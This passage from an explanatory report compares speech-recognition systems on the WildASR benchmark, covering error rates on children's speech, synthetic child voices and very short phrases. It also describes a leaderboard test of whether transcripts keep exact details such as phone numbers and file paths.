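The seven systems also had much higher WERs on WildASR's English recordings of children (18.2% to 29.4%) than on those of adults aged 50 and over (at most 2.9%). The adult recordings must have been very easy, however, because Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 0.2% on them, far below its WER on test-clean. They are therefore a poor test of how well it handles frail or hoarse voices.

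Child speech is scarce in public training data, and fine-tuning on more of it helps. DrivenData's tuned model had a WER of only 5% on children aged 12 and over, though it remained much less accurate on the youngest. Scarcity therefore seems to explain much of the failure on school-age children. For the youngest, it is probably only part of the reason, since many can't yet produce all the sounds of the language.

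Synthetic voices are a poor substitute for real children in these tests. Tay and colleagues used a speech synthesizer to produce child-like versions of the same sentences. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real children's speech. The synthesizer imitated a child's pitch but not the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation. Training data made from synthetic child speech could lack the same features.

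### Short phrases and exact details

In WildASR, very short utterances such as "stop" or "how are you" caused more errors than English-speaking children's speech did. The seven systems had WERs between 38.7% and 73.9% on English clips of fewer than six words. High rates are easier to reach on short clips, since one mistake in a two-word clip gives a WER of 50%. But many of the mistakes were serious, and a separate measure of invented or meaning-changing text gave rates between 20.5% and 38.5%.

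Short phrases are common in everyday speech, but Tay and colleagues suggest that they may be rare in training data because many developers remove very short clips. If so, cleaning can make a varied collection less varied, and adding more sources wouldn't help unless developers also changed their filters. Short clips also give a recognizer little context and sound, so keeping them in the training data might not solve the whole problem.

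For some uses, WER doesn't distinguish well between good and bad transcripts. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test that the leaderboard added in December 2026. The test has 300 recordings of workplace speech containing 1,482 details that must be exactly right, such as phone numbers, file paths and product codes. A language model judges whether each detail can be recovered from the transcript.

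Whisper large-v3 and Parakeet v3 both had a WER of about 10% on these recordings. Whisper preserved 87.31% of the details and Parakeet 78.81%, so Parakeet lost about two-thirds more details than Whisper did. Parakeet has the lower average WER on the leaderboard's short public clips.
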